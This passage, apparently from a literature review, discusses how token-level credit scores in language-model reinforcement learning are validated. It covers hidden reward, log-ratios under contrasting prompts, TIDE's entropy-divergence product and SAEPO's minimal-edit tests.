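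*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* cites a study in which over 90% of the tokens with high "hidden reward" were at high-entropy positions. This result favours probability scores, but hidden reward is itself a learned score, so the overlap doesn't show that either score matches a judge.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran a more controlled test of contrasting prompts. It compared a model's probabilities with and without a user profile such as "morning", on two texts that differed in a few words related to the profile. The probabilities differed most at the changed words. This is encouraging for log-ratios, but the experimenters had designed the test so that only those words were relevant, as in the altered Reddit summaries.

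Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, multiply entropy by the distance between the policy's predictions and the reference model's. They report that perturbation tests support this product as a sign of pivotal steps. In failed answers, however, TIDE reverses the distance term and assigns blame to tokens where the policy stayed close to the reference model. Zhang and colleagues chose this to avoid discouraging exploration, so the blame is not evidence about what caused the failure.

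*SAEPO* (2026) checks its token scores with minimal edits, a design that would suit preference data. It scores tokens using features inside the model. A language model then either inserts one error into a correct step or repairs one in an incorrect step, without changing any other token. On average, both the token scores and the model's success rate when continuing from the edited step fell after an inserted error and rose after a repair. One could test log-ratios in the same way by correcting the second 14 in the eggs response, recomputing both models' probabilities, and having the judge score the two versions.
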